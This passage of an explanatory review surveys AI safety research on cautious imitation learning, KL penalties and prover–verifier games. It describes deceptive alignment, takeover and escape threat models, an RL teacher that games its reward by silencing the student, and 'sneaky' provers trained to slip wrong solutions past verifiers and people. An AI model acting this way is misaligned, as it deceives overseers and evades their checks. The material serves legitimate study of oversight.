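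As in chess, the most human-like policy did not perform best. The imitation model scored highest on realism but caused more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the anchored cars. It did especially badly when it controlled every car, because learning from recordings had given it no practice with drivers who react. In that setting, it had collisions in 6.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the policy anchored to 30 minutes of data.

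The recorded vehicles in the main test cannot react either, and some drive into the trained car from behind, so the comparison counts only collisions that the trained car caused. On the 200 hardest scenarios, the anchored cars' at-fault rate rose from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues did not test their cars with live human drivers, so the evidence for driving is weaker than the evidence for chess and Diplomacy, where the systems played against people.

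## Imitators that ask for help, and the dispute over their safety

A policy cloned from human games always produces a move, even in a position unlike anything in its training data, where it can only guess. Michael Cohen, the critic of Christiano's three-player game, has worked on an imitator that asks the person to decide when it is uncertain. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe the algorithm and prove limits on how often it asks for help and how likely it is to cause events that the person would have avoided.

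Earlier theory, including the guarantee for DAgger, assumes the learner can go back to the start and try again. That is reasonable in a racing game, but a sales representative who offends a client by email cannot restart the relationship. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an imitator that learns on the job instead of in a separate training phase. It relies heavily on the person at first and less as it learns.

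### Acting only where the leading models agree

The imitator starts with a list of models, each a complete guess at the person's policy, and gives each one a prior weight. The list can be infinite. For example, it could contain every program that computes a policy within a certain time limit, with more weight on shorter programs. At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so that models gain weight if they gave high probability to the actions the person chose. The imitator's own actions do not count as evidence.
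2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, θ, it asks the person to choose the action.

Suppose the imitator has three models of a programmer who faces a failing test.

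| Model | Weight | Repairs the code | Edits the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0.3 | 80% | 20% |
| C | 0.1 | 40% | 60% |

If α is 0.2, the imitator keeps A and B but drops C, whose weight is less than 0.2 times the total of 1. It then repairs the code 80% of the time and asks the programmer 20% of the time. If α is 0.05, it keeps all three models, repairs the code 40% of the time and asks 60% of the time. In both cases it never edits the test on its own initiative, because model A gives that action zero probability. An ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages the models by weight, would edit the test 12% of the time.

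Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. Each pick consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or about 531,000, possible models of the agent. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients need a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator made roughly 96% of the picks itself.

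### What the guarantees promise

Let w be the prior weight of the model that matches the person exactly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of this model ever dropping out of the kept set is at most α/w. While it stays in, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. When the imitator asks for help, the person's choice can add at most the same amount again. So at each step, no action is more than twice as likely as it would be if the person were acting alone, and an action the person would never take remains impossible.

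The bound on asking for help is

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ N · α⁻³ · ( 24/w + 12 ),

where N is the number of available actions. The imitator may keep asking forever, but it must do so less and less often. For example, the sum stays finite if the chance of asking at step t is 1/√t, which leads to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

The theorem's bound is too loose to explain why the imitator asked so few questions in the travel-agent test. That test used an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the right-hand side comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum over 32,768 steps can't be more than 32,768.

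Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the person had acted throughout. If the event has probability P under the person, then for very small P its probability under the imitator over t steps is at most roughly

t² · N · α⁻³ · ( 24/w + 12 ) / ( ln(1/P) )³,

leaving aside the α/w chance that the correct model drops out. Because P appears only inside a logarithm, the bound falls very slowly. With two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the full formula gives a value below 1 only if P is less than about 10⁻⁷⁴⁰⁰. The guarantee is much more useful for things the person would never do, since the bound goes to zero as P does.

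All of this requires the list to include an exact model of the person. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, because any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong. The designers must also set α well below w without knowing w, and the paper gives no general guidance on how to estimate w. The results on unlikely events also assume that the environment and the person react the same way regardless of who chose an action. A client who gets annoyed on learning that a machine wrote the email would violate this assumption.

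### The argument from what people have never done

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, an article for *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue more broadly that a sufficiently advanced system trained only to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction, even if it never asks for help. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A system that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

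In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one reader objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. This reader still thought imitation was probably safe, but only because it was unlikely to produce systems with that much power. Another reader pointed out that some extremists do want mass death. A defender of the paper replied that such groups are unlikely to train the most powerful models. The defender added that people usually gain power gradually, so a system that gained it suddenly would already have stopped behaving like a person.

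The first objection is a good one. An imitator with human skills would probably fail to take over the world, as people have, but it would be safe only because it is too weak, and millions of fast copies working together might be strong enough to succeed. The argument then depends on the claim that the people being imitated would not accept extinction. This is true of nearly everyone but not of all people, so the designers have to choose whom to imitate.

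Cohen and Hutter also reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator would be dangerous, restating each in their own words.

### Copying a planner

People plan, so a model that imitates their decisions well should contain something that plans. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that this could be dangerous. A flexible model that favours simple explanations will probably learn only an approximation of human planning. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan with no time limit. A planner like that could seek power as a means to its goal. Krueger says he is very unsure how much this matters, since mistakes in copying people may turn out to be fairly harmless.

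Cohen and Hutter call this the Simplicity of Optimality Argument. In their version, "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator may learn the first instead. They reply that the training data will rule this out, because even someone who spends hours agonising over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from a planner that takes over the world to make sure the paper is good.

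Evidence can quickly outweigh simplicity. For example, if the unlimited planner takes 30 fewer bits to describe than the human model, a Bayesian learner initially favours it by about a billion to one. But if the unlimited planner gives each recorded action half the probability that the human model does, the odds are even after 30 actions and about a billion to one against it after 60.

Cohen and Hutter also consider a model that acts like a person in most contexts but plans without limits in a few. Such a model is more complicated than one that acts like a person everywhere, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. Designers also could not accidentally build a dataset that contains only perfectly planned actions, because people cannot recognise which actions those are.

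The reply is weaker where both kinds of planner would do the same thing. An unlimited planner with an office worker's means might also just answer the emails, because an attempt to seize power would fail. Its records of ordinary office work would look the same as a person's, and the difference would appear only when it had a real opportunity to seize power. The reader pointed out the same gap between ability and willingness in the basic argument.

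In an exchange with Cohen, Krueger called the point about training data a very good argument but did not concede. He imagined a neural network that learns general ideas in sudden steps and refines them later. It might learn to plan before it learned the limits that people put on their plans, and be dangerous in the meantime. Cohen and Hutter argue that if a small change would make a model fit the data better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change. This is a good reason to expect the finished imitator to be accurate, but it doesn't apply to a system that someone uses before the refinement is complete.

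An imitator that asks for help is partly protected here, because if its leading models include both an accurate model of the person and an unlimited planner, it will never choose an action the person would not take. But this protection requires an accurate model, and Krueger's argument starts from the expectation that the learner won't get the process exactly right.

### Goals inside the predictor

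Other arguments are based on the possibility that a predictor could develop an internal process with goals of its own. Cohen and Hutter trace one version to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Dreams of friendliness*. In this version, predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to think about. A process that makes these decisions has the goal of predicting accurately, and it might achieve that goal best by taking control of humanity's resources.

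Cohen and Hutter reply that making one accurate prediction is a short-term goal. They add that the process's choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to, so the simplest model of what those choices do covers only that computation. To plan an escape, the process would need a more complicated model in which its choices could affect the outside world, perhaps by causing a hardware fault, although it has never observed such an effect. Understanding computers would not be enough, because the process would also have to predict the results of actions it has never taken.

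The reply is plausible, but whether it holds depends on how much complexity the extra step adds, which nobody has measured. The step could add little, because a system that predicts people well must already contain a lot of information about computers and how they fail.

A related argument, from a 2023 social media post by Yudkowsky, is that if a system can simulate a person working out how to achieve a goal, then the ability to do such reasoning exists somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that the ability is dangerous by itself. A subroutine might work out which emails a person would send to have computers manufactured, but nothing happens unless somebody sends them. The reasoning is also ordinary human reasoning, which is often a bit lazy. This is a strong reply to the claim that the ability alone is a threat, but it is less reassuring once developers connect the system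 to an email account, because safety then depends on whether the emails it sends are ones a person would send.

Cohen and Hutter's longest reply is to the argument about deceptive alignment in *Risks from learned optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Suppose training produces a network that contains an agent with some goal of its own. The agent believes three things:

- It is running on a computer on Earth.
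- Training will change its parameters if its output differs from what a person would do.
- After deployment, its output will affect the world.

The agent imitates people during training so that its goal survives, then pursues that goal once training is over. This network scores as well on the training data as one that only imitates. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that deceptive alignment might happen.

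Cohen and Hutter first point out that the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, so they don't show that an imitator could turn out this way. Hubinger has said that the argument applies to any kind of machine learning. Cohen and Hutter are right that examples from one method are weak evidence about another, but that doesn't rule out an imitator turning out this way.

They then question whether the agent would hold the beliefs that deception requires. Training rewards accurate predictions, and an agent can predict the next action well without believing that the world will continue after the next parameter update, or that the system in training and the system after deployment are both "itself". A deceptive agent needs these extra beliefs, so it is more complicated than it first appears and less likely to emerge. But this shows only that an agent could predict well without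 them. A model trained on human text may still learn how developers train and deploy AI systems, and it would then only have to apply that knowledge to itself.

Finally, Cohen and Hutter doubt that the agent would survive training. To score well, the network must contain a part that works out what a person would do. The agent can help only by approving that part's output every time, and a fixed "yes" would work just as well. Training should therefore repurpose the agent's parameters for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. The agent cannot steer these changes, because its only real choice is whether to approve.

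This reply is strongest when the agent and the imitating part use separate parameters. If they share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to fade, as a skill does when training no longer exercises it. They acknowledge that the details depend on the network's design and that the argument is not conclusive. Another weakness is that an agent that always approves reduces the network's accuracy little or not at all, so the pressure to remove it may be weak, and training may end before it is gone.

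### Predicting something other than a person

An imitator could also go wrong by forming a false theory of where its data comes from. In his 2016 essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano imagines a predictor that considers many complex explanations of its data. One is that intelligent beings in another universe are broadcasting the data in case a predictor is simulating them. They reproduce human behaviour accurately until the predictor gives this explanation substantial weight, then insert a well-timed "mistake" that leads to an AI serving their interests. Christiano thinks this problem is possible but unlikely in the AI systems people will build.

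Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world at random from all the worlds worth influencing. A predictor could leave out the beings and model its data as coming directly from a random world of that kind, which seems simpler. They add that if the story about the beings were the simplest explanation, we should believe it about our own lives.

Their comparison is convincing only if it takes fewer bits to specify directly which worlds are worth influencing than to describe a simple universe whose inhabitants work out which ones are. They think it does, but neither side can calculate the lengths of the two descriptions.

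Cohen and Hutter find another argument in Gwern Branwen's short story *It looks like you're trying to take over the world* (2022). In it, a model trained to imitate human writing starts to treat its recent actions as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI. It then takes over the world because it predicts that the story would continue that way. Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

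Cohen and Hutter reply that nothing would lead the model to treat its situation as such a story unless somebody set up the text that way. Even then, it would be imitating a human author, who can write that a character takes over the world but doesn't know how to do it. Sending that author's words straight to an internet terminal still wouldn't produce a takeover. This is a good answer to fears of extinction, but it is less reassuring about smaller harms, since many authors could write a convincing fraudulent email for a character to send.

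### A small divergence from the copy

Cohen and Hutter defend the safety of systems trained only to imitate, but they regard highly capable long-term planners trained by reinforcement learning as a real extinction risk. Developers of language models combine imitation with reinforcement learning, and may use a KL penalty to keep the model close to an earlier version that predicts human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this penalty may not prevent behaviour that no person would show, because it measures the distance from a model that imitates people rather than from people themselves.

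Let τ be the person's policy, β the learned copy and π the policy after reinforcement learning. Suppose a programmer never edits tests, but the copy does so 1% of the time because its data can't rule it out. Now consider a system that always edits the test:

- KL(τ ‖ β) = ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. Imitation training makes this quantity small.
- KL(π ‖ β) = ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. The penalty limits this quantity.
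- KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite, because the programmer never edits tests.

If a system edits tests only 1% of the time, as the copy does, its divergence from the copy is zero but its divergence from the programmer is infinite. Making the first two quantities small therefore does not limit the third.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised copy, ξ, that uses Solomonoff induction. This is Bayesian prediction over all computable models, with a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that specifies x. Let U be the function that scores how events turn out, E an event that has never happened before, h the history so far, and v any score below the best that ξ predicts is achievable. Once E happens, some policy π has an expected score above v and satisfies, in bits,

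KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K( v · ξ(h) ),

where d is a small constant and ξ(h) is the probability that ξ gave to the history.

If the goal and the new event are both simple to describe, a policy can score close to the maximum while staying close to the copy, no matter how careful the imitated person was. The last term is the hardest to interpret, but adjusting v can make v · ξ(h) a simple number, though this may lower the score.

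The proof compares each program in the mixture with a variant that behaves identically until E happens and then maximises U. The variant needs only a few extra instructions. If these take 20 bits, it has at least about a millionth of the original's weight. Nothing observed before E can change this ratio, because the two programs make identical predictions until then. After E, the mixture therefore gives at least about a millionth of its weight to maximising U, and switching to that policy adds a one-time KL divergence of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, the unit used for KL elsewhere.

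More training data improves the copy in familiar situations but barely raises the bound, which grows only if the next new event is harder to describe. Simple new events keep occurring, such as the trillionth step of a system's operation, which has never happened before but takes few words to specify. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A system could imitate people until such an event and keep its KL budget for afterwards.

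The theorem matters for safety only if very high scores are harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue that such scores often would be harmful, because a powerful system might get the most reward by taking control of the reward itself. Human anchors worked well in chess, Diplomacy and driving, where a high score is close to what the designers want.

Limiting total variation distance would be a worse safeguard than limiting the KL divergence, even with a perfect copy of the person. A total variation limit of 0.1 would let a system edit tests 10% of the time even if the programmer never does. Any finite limit on the KL divergence would rule this out.

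### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real language model has the same weakness. They used Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text. A policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A second model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received the score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, or pieces of text.

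The teacher's policy had a fixed budget for KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation. Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments with a budget of 20 and four with a budget of 10, but discarded one of those four because its policy had not learned to get nearly as much reward as the others.

With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence, and needed little more to continue it. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns and earn more reward. With a budget of 10, it used almost all of its budget trying to silence the student and sometimes succeeded.

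Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of conversations. The first percentage in each cell is how often the model chose the first system named in the row.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 10 against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| Budget 20 against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| Budget 20 against budget 10 | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

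A budget of 10 lets a system always do something that the copy would do in only about one conversation in 22,000 (e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the teacher was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. But they are guessing about the training data, which they did not examine.

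They also trained the teachers on conversations twice as long with the same total budget, which halves the divergence allowed per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 and rose with a budget of 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token, since a system can diverge once to change its behaviour and then continue with little further divergence.

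The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that reinforcement learning can find a simple behaviour to which the copy assigns low probability and make it common. It does not show that policies with very high rewards are usually simple, and the theorem predicts a catastrophe only if they are. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded because of how this reward function scored empty replies.

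### Don't do anything I mightn't do

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to measure the KL penalty from the cautious imitator that asks for help. If the correct model is among its leading ones, that imitator gives every action a probability no higher than the person's. Lower probabilities in the denominator make the divergence larger, so

KL(π ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ person).

A system that stays within its budget relative to the cautious imitator therefore also stays within that budget relative to the person, and it still cannot do anything the person would never do. In the example with models A, B and C, the ordinary average gives editing the test a probability of 12%, so always editing it uses only ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, of the budget. The cautious imitator gives editing the test a probability of zero, so no finite budget allows it.

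Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter suggested that a penalty measured from the true policy should work without a special remedy, but agreed that nobody can implement one. The cautious imitator is an attempt to get the same protection without knowing the true policy.

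The protection makes the system less able to act by itself. When the leading models disagree, even a sensible action uses up some of the budget. With A, B and C all in the set, always repairing the code uses ln(1/0.4), or about 0.9. In unfamiliar situations, there may be no action that fits within the budget, and the system must then ask the person. Designers can encourage it to act when it can by giving a score of zero to any attempt that stops early. The penalty could also keep a system from using some of its superhuman abilities, though Cohen and colleagues still expect decent superhuman performance.

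The remedy has not been tested, because nobody knows how to build a practical version of the cautious imitator for language models. A natural approximation would be to train several models and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. But the models might all miss the same possibility. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant explanation of the person's behaviour.

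## Prover–verifier games: solutions a weaker checker can follow

Prover–verifier games train a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model or a person, the verifier, can check. Unlike an imitator that asks for help, the prover isn't judged against what a person would do. It can find the solution by any method, and nobody else has to be able to produce it.

### Checking what one could not have found

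Suppose a delivery company wants a round trip through 60 towns that visits each town exactly once and uses only roads its lorries can take. Mathematicians call this a Hamiltonian cycle. There are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ orders of the towns, and no known method finds a valid one quickly on every map. But a clerk who could never have found a valid route can check a proposed one in minutes by ticking off the towns and looking up the 60 roads.

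A single language model can show the same gap. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) considers a model that scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion and doesn't change the probabilities of incorrect answers, the model will score the correct answer higher but still almost never write it. The paper tests this on Hamiltonian cycles with a model of about a billion parameters.

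Replacing the standard "a person could have done it" with "a weaker judge can check it" therefore lets a system use abilities that people lack and removes the need for demonstrations. But the check covers only what the verifier sees. A verifier that reads only the final patch would miss that the system wiped a database along the way. Training can also reward the prover for exploiting the verifier's blind spots, so the game's design has to account for this.

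### A prover that always argues for yes

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, designed a game for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a map has a Hamiltonian cycle. The prover sees the problem x and sends a message z. The verifier reads both and gives a probability v(x, z) that the answer is yes. Each player tries to make its own loss small:

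- verifier's loss = −ln( probability it gives to the correct answer )
- prover's loss = −ln v(x, z)

The prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that answer is correct. The two players' incentives therefore align when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no". Because of this, the verifier can rely on the prover's messages only as far as it can check them.

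A good outcome has two properties. Completeness means that some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is yes. Soundness means that no prover can convince it when the answer is no. A verifier that accepts valid routes and nothing else has both. A verifier could achieve completeness alone by accepting every message, or soundness alone by rejecting every message.

### Who commits first

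Whether an equilibrium of this game has both properties depends on the order in which the players fix their strategies. Suppose half of all maps have a valid route, the verifier cannot tell which without help, and it always gives each answer a probability between 1% and 99%.

If the verifier commits first, it can choose to output 99% when it receives a valid route and 1% otherwise. A prover that sends a route whenever one exists then has an average loss of ½ · 0.01 + ½ · 4.61, or about 2.31, while a prover that sends nothing has a loss of 4.61. The prover therefore does better by sending the routes, and the verifier gets the right answer on every map.

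Now suppose the prover commits first. If it sends routes, the verifier will learn to accept them and to answer no when none arrives, so the prover's loss is again 2.31. If it sends the same empty message every time, the verifier cannot exceed 50% accuracy, and the prover's loss is only ln 2, or 0.69. The prover therefore withholds the routes. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people cannot tell what is true.

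They compared all eight orders in which the players can choose strategies and see the problem.

| Order | Result at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the problem (two orders) | Always complete and sound |
| Both commit at once, then see the problem | May be complete and sound, but the players may also ignore each other |
| Prover commits, then verifier, then both see the problem | Prover hides what it knows |
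| Verifier commits after seeing the problem (four orders) | Verifier can fix on the right answer for that one problem without learning to check anything |

When both players commit at once, they can get stuck without a useful exchange. If the verifier ignores the routes it is sent, the prover gains nothing by sending them, and while the prover sends none, the verifier gains nothing by learning to check them.

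Anil and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation because calculating how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier takes a lot of computation. They then froze the verifier and attacked it to test whether it was a good choice for a player that moves first. In one task, the verifier had to say whether a 10-by-10 image contained a blue plus sign rather than a red one, but it could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the blue plus or, when there was none, of the most convincing patch it could find.

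The frozen verifier still recognised every true claim. It rejected all false claims from a prover that had trained further against it, and 99% when an optimiser adjusted the messages directly. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. (The paper's table labels these figures precision, but a precision of zero is impossible for a verifier that recognises every true claim, so they must be the share of false claims rejected, which the captions call specificity.)

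### Helpful and sneaky provers

Three years later at OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The prover had to solve grade-school math word problems and explain its steps. Depending on its instructions, the same prover tried to get the verifier to accept either a correct solution (the helpful role) or an incorrect one (the sneaky role).

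Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation. Training ran in rounds with two phases:

1. The verifier learned to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover trained by reinforcement learning against the new verifier, switching at random between the two roles.

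Both models returned to their starting parameters at the beginning of each round, so only the verifier's examples carried over. A trick that worked in one round became training data for the next. As in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, this helps keep the game from cycling through the same tricks.

Each solution's reward depended on how its verifier score compared with the average for several solutions to the same problem. A solution at or below the average received −1. A solution above the average received the difference if it suited the prover's role and minus the difference if it did not. For example, a helpful prover received 0.5 for a correct solution that scored 0.5 above average, −0.5 for an incorrect solution with the same score, and −1 for a correct solution that scored below average. A convincing mistake could therefore receive a higher reward than an unconvincing correct answer.

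Kirchner and colleagues chose this because the obvious alternative worked less well. When they gave a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't suit its role, the two roles developed different styles. A very small classifier could then tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones throughout training, so the verifier could succeed by recognising who had written a solution instead of checking it. Under the reward they adopted, the same kind of classifier did little better than chance by the last round. (Other methods want a judge of origin. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, pair one with a separate test of correctness.)

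The verifier became harder to fool, which the researchers measured by training new provers that had only the sneaky role. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation resisted every attack of up to 8,000 training steps, while one with a thousandth remained open to some attacks until the fifth round.

The sneaky solutions also became subtler. In an early one, the prover speculated about why a boy was selling lemonade and what his relatives might want. A later one addresses a problem in which Tom and Jerry split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution's only error is calculating 1150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which leads it to round up to four gallons instead of three and conclude that each should pay $100 instead of $75.

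### Forty-five seconds per solution

The researchers call a solution "legible" if it is clear and easy to check. To test legibility, they gave 75 people at most 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. The judges saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from different stages of training, and nobody told them whether they had judged correctly. Each judge worked for at most four hours, to limit practice and fatigue. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded from their analysis four judges who did no better than chance.

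For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained the prover for correctness alone, using a program that checked its final answer against the known one. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The judges became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the judges made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

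A small KL penalty pulled the model towards its starting point, which had learned from human-written derivations, but this was not enough to keep the solutions readable.

The judges became faster and more accurate over the rounds of the game. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's, though the prover now solved many more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap the legibility tax, a term they take from co-author Jan Leike. OpenAI reports that the game kept half of the improvement from training for correctness alone.

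They suspect that their method overstates the tax, because the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. A model that could solve the problem in its own way and then write an explanation might lose less accuracy. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its parameters with the sneaky prover.

### From a small model to a person

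No person gave feedback on legibility during training, so the judges' improvement is evidence that training solutions to be checkable by a small model can also make them easier for people to check. The method needs a suitable verifier, however. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation was too weak, and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense about "useful concepts" and "naming conventions". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to follow. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computation produced similar training patterns. The researchers could not rule out that poor settings caused the two failures.

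The main test also left out deliberate deception, because the incorrect solutions its 75 judges saw came from provers meant to give correct ones. The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot with 10 judges, who had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. They caught most of the errors, but the share they caught fell in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have distorted this result. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice cannot, since it should have made the judges better.

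If the decline is real, the model's skill at deceiving the verifier carries over to people, as legibility does. The training that makes honest solutions easier for people to check would then also produce a model that is better at misleading them. A developer could use that model to train systems that find errors, as the researchers suggest, but would have to keep it from being used elsewhere.

A robust verifier also does not guarantee readable solutions. In another version of the game, the prover had no roles and maximised the verifier's score. The verifier became more robust by several measures, but the judges in the pilot did not become significantly more accurate.

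The comparison is also limited because most adults can solve grade-school problems if they have enough time. The 45-second limit made the judges weaker than the prover, but a hurried person is in a different position from someone reading a proof that would be beyond them however long they had. The result supports using small models to make easy material quicker to check, but it is much weaker evidence that this helps people judge work they could not have done.

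### When nobody knows the answer

The game relies on known answers. A program compares each solution's final number with the correct one, and the result labels the verifier's training examples and determines whether each solution suits the prover's role. A research question or a long-term business plan has no such answer at training time.

Developers could train on problems with known answers and hope that the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over to other problems. Kirchner and colleagues expect training on varied subjects to help, but they used only one dataset and did not test this. They also suggest replacing known answers with other signals, such as whether several attempts agree or whether a solution convinces a judge. Relying on a judge is risky, because when they trained the prover only to raise the verifier's score, the prover's accuracy in early rounds eventually fell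 below 20%, and they stopped the round there. Even in that experiment, they used known answers to train the verifier between rounds.

Some tasks also lack steps that anyone could write down. People recognise faces easily, for instance, but find it hard to explain how they know whose face it is.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tested the idea that one model should find the answer and another should explain it. Kim and Lee first trained a solver for correctness alone. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong answer in its sneaky role.

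Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. In the 2024 game, a complete prover must be right about every problem. They require only that the verifier accept the solutions that are right. The system can then still be checked when the solver makes mistakes, as long as the verifier rejects the wrong answers. During training, the faithful translator gains reward for convincing solutions when the solver is right and loses reward for them when the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee proved that when the verifier commits first, the game's equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound.

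Their solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B, which has about a fifth as many parameters. They used 16,000 grade-school problems and also rebuilt the 2024 game with the same models. The table compares their results with the approximate figures they give for the earlier study.

| Training | Accuracy in 2024 study | Accuracy in 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
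| None | – | 9.6% |
| Correctness alone | about 80% | 57.0% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | about 60% | 22.3% |
| Solver with translator | – | 56.9% |

The ordinary game lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points here, compared with about 20 in 2024, while the translator barely lowered it. On new problems, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The rebuilt game only partly replicated the 2024 one, because it used a different training algorithm and a different loss for the verifier, gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, and stopped after four rounds, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Kim and Lee add that their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of its low score.

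They did not test people, so the study shows that the translator keeps the solver's accuracy but not that it makes the solutions easier to judge. One of their examples gives reason to doubt that it does. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out the two daily figures, 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes almost the same steps and answers 126. A reader who followed only the written steps might well prefer the wrong solution, because its last line matches its answer.

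This can happen because the program checks the final answer and not the argument. A translator's explanation may also differ from the way the solver found the answer. This difference is acceptable if the aim is to check a sum, but developers who want to inspect how the solver reasoned need to keep its own trace readable.

### Legibility without a game

Current reasoning models have generally not been trained against a weak verifier, so their legibility is a by-product of other training. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured the legibility of 12 open models, using 84,396 of the texts that the models write while working towards an answer. They gave a weak model the opening part of a text, asked it to finish the problem, and recorded how its success rate changed as they showed it more of the text.

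More accurate models tended to be less useful to the weak models. The rank correlation between accuracy and usefulness was −0.39, on a scale from −1 (opposite orderings) to 1 (identical orderings). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 at 81% but came eleventh for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was one exception, coming third for accuracy and first for usefulness. The trade-off looks like a tendency of current training that is not inevitable.

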